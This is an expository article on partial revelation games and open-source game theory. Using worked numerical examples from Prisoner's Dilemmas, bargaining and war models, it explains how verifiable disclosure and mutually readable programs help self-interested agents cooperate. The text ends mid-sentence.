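# Partial revelation games and open-source game theory: what agents must disclose to cooperate

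## Two models of agents that can show each other how they decide

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what all of them choose. These participants, called players, may be people, firms, states, or software acting for any of these. In most textbook models, players know the rules but cannot look inside one another, so each picks an action based on what it expects the others to do. Two bodies of theory drop that restriction. In one, players can prove facts about themselves before they act, such as how highly they value a certain outcome. In the other, players delegate their decisions to computer programs that can read one another before choosing. Both are used to study how far such openness helps self-interested agents cooperate.

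The disclosure models come from economics. According to Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Grossman and Milgrom introduced the idea in 1981 in papers about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The program models came later and span economics and computer science. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the basic idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its formal development to a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the whole area "open-source game theory", by analogy with software whose code anyone may inspect.

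### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

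The game's four payoffs have conventional names. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the "temptation" payoff of 3 and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff of −1. Each player gets the "reward" of 2 if both cooperate and the "punishment" of 0 if both defect. In the table below, the players are Row and Column, and Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
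|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers can describe a trade. Suppose each player owns something worth 1 to itself and 3 to the other player, and must decide whether to hand it over without seeing the other's decision. If both give, each gains 2; if only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which two people each own a cap in the colour the other would prefer. The dilemma arises in any exchange where the parties cannot enforce delivery.

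If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperating. Column faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, when both could have got 2 by cooperating.

This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of action for every player such that no player would do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell of the table. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium,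 although both players would do better if both cooperated.

If the same two players expect to meet again, each can punish the other's defection later, so cooperation may be in their interest. The two models cover only a single encounter, where later punishment is impossible.

### Private types and the disclosure stage

In the Prisoner's Dilemma as described, both players know every payoff in the table, but in practice players often lack some of this information. A negotiator rarely knows what a deal is worth to the other side, and a state may not know how strong a rival's army is. Game theorists model this by giving each player a *type*, which is everything relevant that the player knows about itself and the others do not. The type may include the player's utility function (the rule that assigns a payoff to each outcome), its strength, or the location of its weak points.

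Each player *i* has a set *Tᵢ* of possible types. Before play, chance draws a type *tᵢ* for every player from a probability distribution that they all know, and each player sees only its own type. The payoff *uᵢ(t, a)* depends on the full list of types *t* and the list of actions *a*. Everyone knows the function *uᵢ*, but someone who does not know *tᵢ* cannot work out what player *i* would get from a given outcome, and so does not know *i*'s preferences in the ordinary sense. A strategy specifies what the player would do for each type it might have.

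For example, suppose the payoffs 2, 0 and −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma stay the same, but each player's temptation payoff is 1, 3 or 5, and only that player knows which. Defection still dominates for a player of type 3 or 5. But against a cooperator, a player of type 1 gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it would like to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return. Two players of type 1 who knew each other's types could settle on mutual cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. If they do not know, each has to weigh the chance that the other is of type 3 or 5.

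The disclosure models add a stage between learning one's type and acting. In this stage each player names a set of types, and the set must contain its true type. The other players see the set, rule out every type that lies outside it, and then choose their actions in the *base game*, the interaction whose actions and payoffs finally matter. For a player of type 3 in the example, the possibilities are these:

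- Full disclosure: the player names {3}, and the others know its type exactly.
- Partial disclosure: the player names {3, 5} or {1, 3}, and the others can rule out one type.
- No disclosure: the player names {1, 3, 5}, which everyone knew already.

It cannot name {1}, {5} or {1, 5}, because none of these contains 3. The disclosure is therefore *verifiable*, meaning that a player may withhold information but cannot give false information. Ordinary talk has no such guarantee, and neither do the "direct revelation" mechanisms of auction theory, in which participants report their types to a central body and may lie if lying benefits them.

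The two partial disclosures each leave two types open, but they differ in how useful they are. The others learn from {3, 5} that the player has a dominant reason to defect, though not how strong that reason is. {1, 3} leaves open whether the player has such a reason at all, and cooperation depends on that. The usefulness of a partial disclosure therefore depends on which types it separates, and counting the types it eliminates can be misleading.

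The sets a player can name depend on its evidence. Hagenbach and colleagues model this by giving each type its own list of available messages. A message proves that the sender is one of the types that could have sent it. If only types 1 and 3 can obtain a certain audit certificate, showing it proves only {1, 3}. In their model the players disclose simultaneously and publicly, and disclosing does not itself lower their payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, let a player show different sets to different recipients, which matters when one of the recipients might misuse the information. In one of their examples, a country's type consists of the strength of its army and the place where it is vulnerable, and an inspection that establishes the strength also exposes the vulnerable place. The country therefore cannot prove that it is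 strong without revealing where it is vulnerable.

This literature has no settled vocabulary. "Partial revelation game" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for games of this class in which the type includes the utility function, and no author seems to define a game under the name "utility revelation". *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) presents an early general model in which agents may reveal some or all of their information through certifiable statements before they play. DiGiovanni and Clifton used "revelation" in a workshop version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), and "disclosure" a year later. The phrase "revelation game" by itself can mislead, because Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011), in *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, use it more narrowly for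 a two-player bargaining game in which each side may truthfully reveal its private goal, in full or not at all, before the offers begin. They tested this game with people and software agents.

### Program games and program equilibrium

A player who has disclosed its type, even completely, can still take any action. In the program models, each player instead writes and submits a program that determines its action. The program takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs either an action in the base game or a set of probabilities with which to take each action. Once the programs are submitted, the players have no decisions left to make. Critch and colleagues describe this as a two-level game in which the programs play the base game and their designers play a higher-level game, the *program game*, where the available moves are programs.

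A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. If *Uᵢ(p)* is the payoff that player *i* gets when the submitted programs *p* = (*p₁*, …, *pₙ*) run, then *p* is a program equilibrium when no player *i* can raise *Uᵢ* by changing only *pᵢ*.

"Program" has a broad meaning in this literature. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts software code, AI model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, provided that the other side can inspect them. The players can also be software. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner) tests whether large language models can play such games.

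The obvious programs to submit in the Prisoner's Dilemma ignore their input and either always cooperate or always defect. If only these were available, the program game would be no different from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But a computer can treat a program both as instructions to carry out and as a file to compare with other files. Tennenholtz (2004) makes use of this in *Program Equilibrium*, and credits the observation to John von Neumann. Tennenholtz's program compares the text of player 1's program with the text of player 2's, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. Later authors call it CliqueBot.

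When both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, however it works, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The deviator then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither player can gain by deviating, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

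In the base game, defecting from mutual cooperation raised a player's payoff from 2 to 3, assuming the other player's *action* stayed fixed. In the program game, the other player's *program* stays fixed, but its action changes in response to the deviation, so the deviating player cannot get 3. The table below gives the payoffs when each player chooses among the three programs mentioned so far.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Identical-code program |
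|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Identical-code program** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two cells are equilibria. One is the bottom-right cell, where both players cooperate. The other is the pair of programs that always defect, because a player facing such a program gets at most 0 whatever it submits. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that when a base game has a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, programs that play those actions form a program equilibrium. Letting programs read one another therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma without removing mutual defection, and the players still have to coordinate on the cooperative pair. With Tennenholtz's program, they must agree on the text to the last character, which is too fragile for practical use.

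The construction requires every program to finish running and return an action. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a simple language without loops and assigning a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. The text that the others read must also be the text that runs. This holds in his setting because one computer stores and executes all the files, but agents running on separate machines have no such guarantee.

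The identical-code program doesn't contain the players' payoffs, so someone who reads it learns exactly when it will cooperate but nothing about what its designer wants. A disclosed type reveals what a player wants, but not when it will cooperate.

| | Partial revelation game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| **What an agent discloses** | A set of types that contains its true type, and so all, some or none of its private information | The full text of the program that will choose its action |
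| **What others can condition on** | The disclosed set, when they choose their own actions | The program's text, and whatever they can work out from it about its behaviour |
| **What others must verify** | That the true type lies in the disclosed set | That the program they read is the one that will run |

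## Telling a lack of information from a lack of commitment

Disclosing a type helps agents who could reach an agreement if they knew each other's payoffs, whereas submitting a program helps agents who know what they would like to agree on but cannot trust each other to carry it out. Anyone designing an arrangement for cooperation should therefore first find out which problem the agents have. The distinction is especially clear in the study of war.

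### Fearon's two causes of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with rational leaders would ever fight. War is costly, so both sides would do better to settle beforehand. In his example, two parties must divide $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. If neither side is risk-seeking and the prize is divisible, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

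Since such a range exists, an explanation of war has to show what stops the states from settling somewhere inside it. Fearon finds two main answers. (He considers a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, but thinks it weaker because states can usually add side payments.)

States with no private information may still fight because they cannot commit to a deal. Suppose that in the $100 example whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.8. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60. To remove the temptation to attack, a split would have to give each side at least $60, but there is only $100 to divide. Both sides still prefer an even split to open war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. In Fearon's model this happens when the first striker's advantage in the probability of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs. He doubts that the advantage has often been so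 large, and regards preventive war as the more common case. A rising state cannot commit to keeping its demands modest once it is strong, so its declining rival may choose to fight now.

The same problem arises in peaceful settings. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. But each fund gains 10,000 units by switching from the climate to its own streets, whatever the other does. Publishing the funds' values wouldn't change this, because both funds already know them.

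Fearon's other answer combines private information with an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information alone would not explain war, because a state unsure whether its rival would fight could ask. In his model, state A chooses how much territory to demand without knowing how costly war would be for state B. B may first announce what it would fight for. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, every type of B would make that announcement, including those with no intention of fighting. A therefore learns nothing useful, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to bluster.

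Providing evidence can also be a problem. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance. Japan could not have corrected Russia's estimate with claims alone, and revealing its war plan would have made it less likely to win.

Fearon's historical cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, though not how often each operates. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes have lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning, but Fearon concedes that he knew of no clear instance. However, leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's *willingness* to fight.

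### Why private values can block a sale

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can block agreement in ordinary trade, whatever the bargaining rules. They consider one seller, one buyer and one object, and each trader knows only its own value for the object. A bargaining procedure is *ex post efficient* here if a sale takes place exactly when the buyer values the object more. It is *incentive compatible* if no trader gains by pretending to have a different value, and *individually rational* if each trader, knowing its own value, does not expect to lose by taking part. If the two values are independent and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's, no procedure has all three properties without outside money.

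Suppose the seller's value is 10 or 80, the buyer's is 20 or 90, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the total gain from a sale.

| | Buyer's value is 20 | Buyer's value is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's value is 10** | 10 | 80 |
| **Seller's value is 80** | No gain | 10 |

An efficient procedure must produce a sale in three of the four cases. When the values are 10 and 20, the price can be at most 20. When they are 80 and 90, it must be at least 80. The price in the third case, 10 and 90, is *P*.

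A seller with value 10 could pose as one with value 80. It would lose the sale to a low-value buyer, but would sell to a high-value buyer for at least 80 and gain at least 70. Since it meets each kind of buyer half the time, posing earns it at least 35 on average. An honest seller gains at most 10 from a low-value buyer and *P* − 10 from a high-value buyer, an average of at most *P*/2. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as posing only if *P* is at least 70. A buyer with value 90 can likewise pose as one with value 20, and honesty is at least as profitable for this buyer only if *P* is at most 30, so no price meets both conditions.

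Entry fees and other side payments do not help. The seller must receive at least 42.5 on average over its two types to be honest and willing to take part, while the buyer will pay at most 32.5. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 10.

A cleverer negotiation would not solve the problem either. A coordinator could replace any bargaining game by privately asking both traders for their values and then playing the strategies they would have used. If a trader could gain by lying to the coordinator, they could also have gained in the original game by acting as if they had a different value. By this argument, the *revelation principle*, one can study every possible negotiation by looking only at procedures in which traders report their values honestly.

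The theorem covers values spread over whole ranges, however, so it may not hold in small examples. Myerson and Satterthwaite give one in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, with each side free to refuse, then produces every worthwhile sale. This solution fails if the values in between have even a small probability.

They also work out the loss when both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. In a simple game that achieves this, both traders name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with value 60 offers about 48, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 20 in total. About 44 percent of the worthwhile sales fail,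 but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so the traders lose only about 16 percent of the total gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that the value traders put on the object doesn't depend on how much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that without this assumption, two traders can sometimes trade efficiently. A later version of the paper lists other exceptions, including markets with many buyers and sellers, where the efficiency loss shrinks towards zero as their number grows.

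### One population under both remedies

The Prisoner's Dilemma with private temptation payoffs has both problems. Suppose there are now only two types of agent. Type 3 has the standard temptation payoff of 3, and type 1 has a temptation payoff of 1. The reward, punishment and sucker payoffs are still 2, 0 and −1. Agents are paired at random from a large population in which 40 percent are type 1, and each agent knows only its own type.

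Let *q* be the probability that the other agent cooperates. A type 1 agent expects 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 from cooperating and *q* from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when 3*q* − 1 ≥ *q*, or *q* ≥ 1/2. But type 3 agents always defect, so *q* cannot exceed 0.4 even if every type 1 agent cooperates. At *q* = 0.4, a type 1 agent would expect 0.2 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting. Type 1 agents therefore defect, as does everyone else, and every agent gets 0.

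Talking before the game would not help. If type 1 agents cooperated with anyone who claimed to be type 1, a type 3 agent would make that claim and get a payoff of 3. This is the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes.

With verifiable disclosure, type 1 agents can prove their type, and two of them who meet can cooperate. Such meetings make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of pairings. The other 84 percent include at least one type 3 agent, for which defection still strictly dominates. Its partner knows this and defects too. Two type 3 agents who know everything about each other still face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

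Now suppose that agents cannot disclose their types but can submit programs, and that all submit Tennenholtz's identical-code program. Every program then cooperates, and an agent that deviates gets at most 0 instead of 2, as in the standard game. This holds for both types, because they differ only in what they get from defecting against a cooperator, and no change of program leads to that outcome. Cooperation is therefore possible in every pairing, although no agent learns another's type.

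| | Pairings in which both can cooperate | Expected payoff of type 1 | Expected payoff of type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither remedy** | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Verifiable disclosure** | 16% | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Identical-code programs** | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows give what each remedy makes possible. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both.

### When the right action depends on the type

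Programs do well in this population because mutual cooperation is a good outcome for every pair of types, so a designer can write it into the program in advance. In the sale, however, trade is efficient in only three of the four cases, and a program that lacks the traders' values cannot determine which case applies.

Suppose both traders submit a program that fixes a price and lets either side refuse. At a price of 50, the object changes hands only when the values are 10 and 90. At 85, it also changes hands when they are 80 and 90. No single price works in all three cases, because a buyer with value 20 will not pay more than 20 and a seller with value 80 will not accept less than 80. The program could instead compute a price from values that the traders enter. But a seller with value 10 could enter 80, and the earlier calculation shows that under any efficient price rule either this seller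 or the high-value buyer gains by lying. The programs can make the traders abide by the rule, but they cannot check whether the entered values are true.

Verifiable disclosure removes this obstacle. If both traders prove their values, they can trade at the midpoint, which is 15, 50 or 85 in the three cases. A seller with value 10 might prefer to keep quiet, so the result also depends on how buyers interpret silence. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that earlier work on program equilibrium did not consider private information.

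A dominant strategy stays dominant after agents reveal their utility functions, and a commitment does not give agents information they lack. Anyone who claims that transparency will secure cooperation should therefore specify what becomes transparent and whether a lack of information or a lack of commitment was preventing cooperation.

### Diagnosing a failure

A designer can tell the two problems apart by imagining a perfect remedy for each. The diagnosis may differ between pairings, as in the 40 percent example. The problems can also make each other worse. Fearon suggests, for instance, that a large first-strike advantage narrows the range of enforceable deals, which makes private information harder to overcome.

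1. If all the agents knew one another's types, would anyone still gain by breaking the agreement they all want? If so, they lack commitment. The sign is that agents who understand each other perfectly still defect, as the two charitable funds do. They need something that ties each agent's action to the other's, such as a conditional program or an enforceable contract.

2. If the agents could enforce any agreement but kept their types private, would the best agreement depend on those types, and would some type gain by posing as another? If both answers are yes, they lack information. The signs are that worthwhile deals fail in some pairings, and that asking does not help because every type would give the same answer. They need verifiable disclosure of the facts on which the best agreement depends.

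3. Do both tests reveal a problem? If a buyer and a seller with private values also cannot enforce delivery, proving their values will not make them deliver, and binding programs will not tell them the right price. They need both remedies, and may want to make disclosure itself conditional on the other side's commitment.

4. Does neither test reveal a problem? Two type 1 agents who know each other's types may still both defect, if each expects the other to. What they lack is a shared expectation. Fearon thinks that communication should easily solve this when only a few parties are involved, since neither has a reason to mislead the other about what it will do.

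## Deciding how much of one's utility function to reveal

Verifiable disclosure can help only if agents choose to use it. An agent can stay silent about its type, but the others will draw conclusions from its silence. Under simple assumptions these conclusions are so unfavourable that every agent ends up disclosing everything.

### Why silence gives an agent away

Grossman and Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and economists now call the process *unraveling*. Suppose an agent's type is 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The type is the agent's value to a receiver, like the quality of a seller's goods. The agent can prove its type for free or say nothing. The receiver then pays the value it expects, and the agent wants the highest payment possible.

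If every type stayed silent, the receiver would pay the average, 2.5. Types 3 and 4 can get more by proving their type, so they disclose. A receiver who expects this knows that a silent agent is of type 1 or 2, and pays it only 1.5. Type 2 can now get more by disclosing, which leaves only type 1 silent. Type 1 gets 1 whether or not it discloses.

| Types that stay silent | Payment for silence | Silent types that would gain by disclosing |
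|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Only full revelation is stable. Whenever the receiver cannot tell two or more types apart, it pays their average, so the highest type among them gains by proving its type. Partial disclosure unravels in the same way. If types 3 and 4 both named the set {3, 4}, each would get 3.5, and type 4 would do better by naming {4}. In equilibrium, the receiver can therefore assume that an agent is the lowest type in the set it names.

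The same reasoning applies to the sale in which the seller's value is 10 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 90. Suppose a binding rule sets the price halfway between the two values. Every seller would like the buyer to think its value is 80, because that raises the price. A seller whose value is 80 can prove it, so buyers can assume a silent seller has value 10. Likewise, sellers can assume a silent buyer has value 90. A seller with value 10 therefore gains nothing by staying silent.

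In both examples, all the types would like to be mistaken for the same type. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a more general condition from Hagenbach and colleagues. If we draw an arrow from each type to every type it would like to pass for, and the arrows never form a loop, full unraveling is guaranteed. A secret location can produce a loop. A country with a weak point in the north would like its rival to think the weak point is in the south, and vice versa. Silence then doesn't point to either location over the other, so the country can keep its secret.

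Unraveling also stops once further detail would not change what the receiver does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with private temptation payoffs, an agent is willing to cooperate with a cooperator if its temptation payoff is below the reward of 2. If temptation payoffs could be any number from 0 to 5, an agent could prove that its own is below 2 and reveal nothing more. Its partner has no use for the exact figure, so the agent loses nothing by withholding it.

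### Why agents may stay silent anyway

Disclosure may cost something, such as an auditor's fee. If it costs 0.6 in the four-type example, types 1 to 4 keep 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4 after proving their type. When everyone is silent, each type gets 2.5, so only type 4 gains by disclosing. The remaining types then get their average, 2, for staying silent, so type 3 discloses to get 2.4. Types 1 and 2 now get 1.5 each for silence. Type 2 would keep only 1.4 if it disclosed, so both stay silent.

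The same cost also allows another equilibrium. If the receiver expects type 2 to disclose, it pays only 1 for silence, so type 2 prefers to disclose and keep 1.4. An agent in the middle of the range therefore needs to know how the receiver will interpret silence to decide whether to disclose. Both equilibria are possible at any cost between 0.5 and 1. At a cost below 0.5, only type 1 stays silent, and the receiver still learns everything.

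The ability to disclose makes these agents worse off on average. If none of them could prove anything, each would get 2.5. When types 3 and 4 disclose, the average payment is still 2.5, but half the agents spend 0.6, so the average payoff falls to 2.2. In this example, information only changes how much each agent gets. In a negotiation, it may also make a deal possible, and disclosure is worthwhile only if the gain from that deal is larger than the amount spent on disclosing.

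Receivers may also doubt whether a silent agent *could* have disclosed. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace this explanation to papers by Dye in 1985 and Shin in 1994. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the agents of each type have no evidence, and the receiver cannot tell which. Types 3 and 4 disclose if they can. The silent agents are then all of types 1 and 2 and half of types 3 and 4, and their average value is (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 2)/3, or about 2.17. A type 2 agent with evidence therefore does better by staying silent. If only a fifth of agents lacked evidence, silence would bring no more than about 1.8, and type 2 would disclose. A designer who wants unraveling should therefore give every agent a means of proof and make sure everyone knows that every agent has one.

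Some agents disclose nothing even when disclosure is free and everyone knows they can disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from a 2015 paper by Kovenock, Morath and Münster. Two firms compete for a prize by spending money. The firm that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each can prove its value before they compete. In one equilibrium, neither firm proves its value, and a firm with value *s* spends *s*²/2.

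A firm with value 0.8 spends 0.32 and wins with probability 0.8, for an expected payoff of 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. If the firm proved its value while its rival stayed silent, any rival with a value above about 0.37 would spend more than before. A rival with value 0.8 would spend about 0.41, and the firm's expected payoff would fall to about 0.23. Each firm therefore has a good reason to stay silent, but the result is wasteful because, on average, the two firms together spend 1/3 to win a prize worth 2/3 to the winner.

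Types with several dimensions can also cause problems. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example based on a 2018 paper by Martini. Warriors are camped on a square map, with their village along the left and bottom edges. Their strength is the smaller of their two coordinates, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the village and an attacker cannot agree on how to divide some territory, the attacker drops paratroopers and wants them to land near the warriors. The village wants the paratroopers to land far from both of its edges. The village can prove exactly where the warriors are, prove only that they are within some area, or say nothing.

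In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, the village discloses the camp's position only if both coordinates are above about 0.38. The remaining positions form an L-shaped strip along the two edges. If the village is silent, the attacker's best guess is the average position in the strip, about (0.38, 0.38). The smaller coordinate of every position in the strip is at most 0.38, so a silent village never loses by letting the attacker guess. In the four-type example, the best silent type was always above the average and wanted to leave the group, but here no silent type is above the average in both coordinates. About 62 percent of villages stay silent, and all of them end up fighting.

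### A country that refuses inspection

Fear of exploitation is the obstacle in DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, a model of war adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight for the whole territory. In this version, which uses illustrative numbers, country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 knows how strong its army is, while country 1 thinks there is a 0.3 chance that country 2's army is strong.

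From war, a strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and a weak one expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Country 1 therefore has two offers worth considering:

- If it offers 0.6, country 2 accepts whatever its strength, and country 1 keeps 0.4.
- If it offers 0.2, only a weak country 2 accepts. Country 1 keeps 0.8 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 it fights a strong opponent, from which it expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Its average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

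Country 1 offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights. Both would have preferred a peaceful division that gave country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8. Country 1 would offer 0.6 only if it thought the chance that country 2 was strong was above two-thirds. Country 2 cannot raise that estimate by claiming to be strong, because a weak country would make the same claim.

Country 2's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and country 1 can launch a sneak attack on one of them whether or not there is a war. If country 1 attacks the right place, it gains, say, 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.15. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2. Without further information, country 1 would lose an average of 0.05 by attacking, so it does not attack. Country 2 can invite inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find the weak point.

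If a strong country 2 accepts inspection, country 1 offers 0.6 and then attacks the weak point. Country 2 ends up with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it refuses. A weak country 2 also refuses, since inspection would reduce its payoff from 0.2 to 0.05. Because both types refuse, country 1 learns nothing from the refusal and offers 0.2 as before, which leads to war whenever country 2 is strong.

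The outcomes when country 2 is strong are as follows.

| What country 2 proves | What happens | Payoff of country 2 | Payoff of country 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Country 2 rejects 0.2 and they fight | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Its strength and its weak point | Country 2 accepts 0.6 and country 1 attacks the weak point | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Its strength alone | Country 2 accepts 0.6 and there is no attack | 0.6 | 0.4 |

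Country 1 could promise not to attack, but it would gain by breaking the promise once the inspectors had reported. This problem would be avoided if the inspection took place only if country 1 had already bound itself.

The same difficulty can arise between firms. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention an example by Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues in which a firm stays silent to protect a secret technology, and so also withholds information that would have been useful to share. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI systems could face this problem too. If an agent had to share all the parameters of a neural network to prove one fact about itself, it might expose something that others could exploit.

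### Proving one fact and withholding another

Suppose that country 2 can prove that it is strong without revealing where its weak point is, perhaps with a cryptographic proof that establishes one attribute and hides the rest. A strong country 2 with its weak point in the first place proves that its type is in the set {strong and first place, strong and second place}. Country 1 learns that its opponent is strong and offers 0.6. It still thinks the weak point is equally likely to be in either place, so it does not attack. There is no war, and if country 2 does not disclose its strength, country 1 infers that it is weak.

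Each country reveals one part of its type, its strength, but hides the other, the location, because every country would like to look strong, while no location is the best one for others to suspect. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this result *partial unraveling*. The agreement does not depend on the hidden location.

Their general result gives the conditions under which this is enough. It assumes that the agents can make conditional commitments about their actions, though not about their disclosures, and that each agent can name any set containing its type. Once unraveling has run its course, some types remain possible. A set of payoffs is then achievable in equilibrium if and only if it meets three conditions:

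- It is *feasible*, meaning that some joint plan of action produces it.
- It is *interim individually rational*, meaning that each type gets at least what it could secure if the others jointly punished it without revealing their own types.
- It is *incentive compatible* with respect to whatever is still hidden, meaning that no agent would gain by lying about the part of its type that it has not disclosed.

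The third condition is much weaker than requiring honesty about the whole type. Without any disclosure, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.6. Once strength has unraveled, it cannot do so, and neither type would get a better deal by lying about the location. By contrast, if the price depends on a buyer's exact value, a buyer who proves only that its value is below 60 still gains by understating it, so that disclosure is not enough.

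A designer can therefore start from the intended agreement, list the facts on which it depends, and check that agents will disclose those facts voluntarily. Agents can keep everything else private. This may not always be possible. The village in the earlier example could disclose any part of its type, yet most types disclosed nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton know of no general account of when partial unraveling leaves an efficient, incentive-compatible agreement, and call this an open question.

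### When the other side takes the whole gain

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that a strong country 2 would prefer to prove its strength if doing so did not expose a weak point. But in the numerical example, its payoff is 0.6 whether it proves its strength or fights. This is because country 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it can offer exactly what war is worth to country 2 and keep the whole gain from peace. Peaceful disclosure and silence followed by war are therefore both equilibria. Any risk of exposing the weak point would make country 2 prefer silence.

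This would change under a bargaining procedure that split the gain from peace equally once both countries knew country 2's strength. A strong country 2 would then get 0.7, so it would have a definite reason to prove its strength. It would accept even an inspection that exposed its weak point, provided that an attack lowered its payoff by less than 0.1. An agent's willingness to reveal its utility function therefore depends on how much of the resulting gain it expects to keep.

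*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents who gain nothing from being fully known, because the other side would use the information to leave them with the least they would accept. It compares the payoffs such agents can achieve by disclosing with those an intermediary could arrange if it knew the agent's type and could commit in advance to what it would tell the other side. The two sets of possible payoffs are almost identical. But some of the disclosure equilibria leave the agent worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

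A small example shows how this can happen. A seller with no costs names a price to a buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely. If the buyer cannot prove anything, the seller's best price is 2. It then sells two times out of three and earns 4/3 on average, whereas a price of 1 or 3 would earn it 1. A buyer with value 3 gains 1, and the others gain nothing. If the buyer *can* prove its value, there are at least two equilibria:

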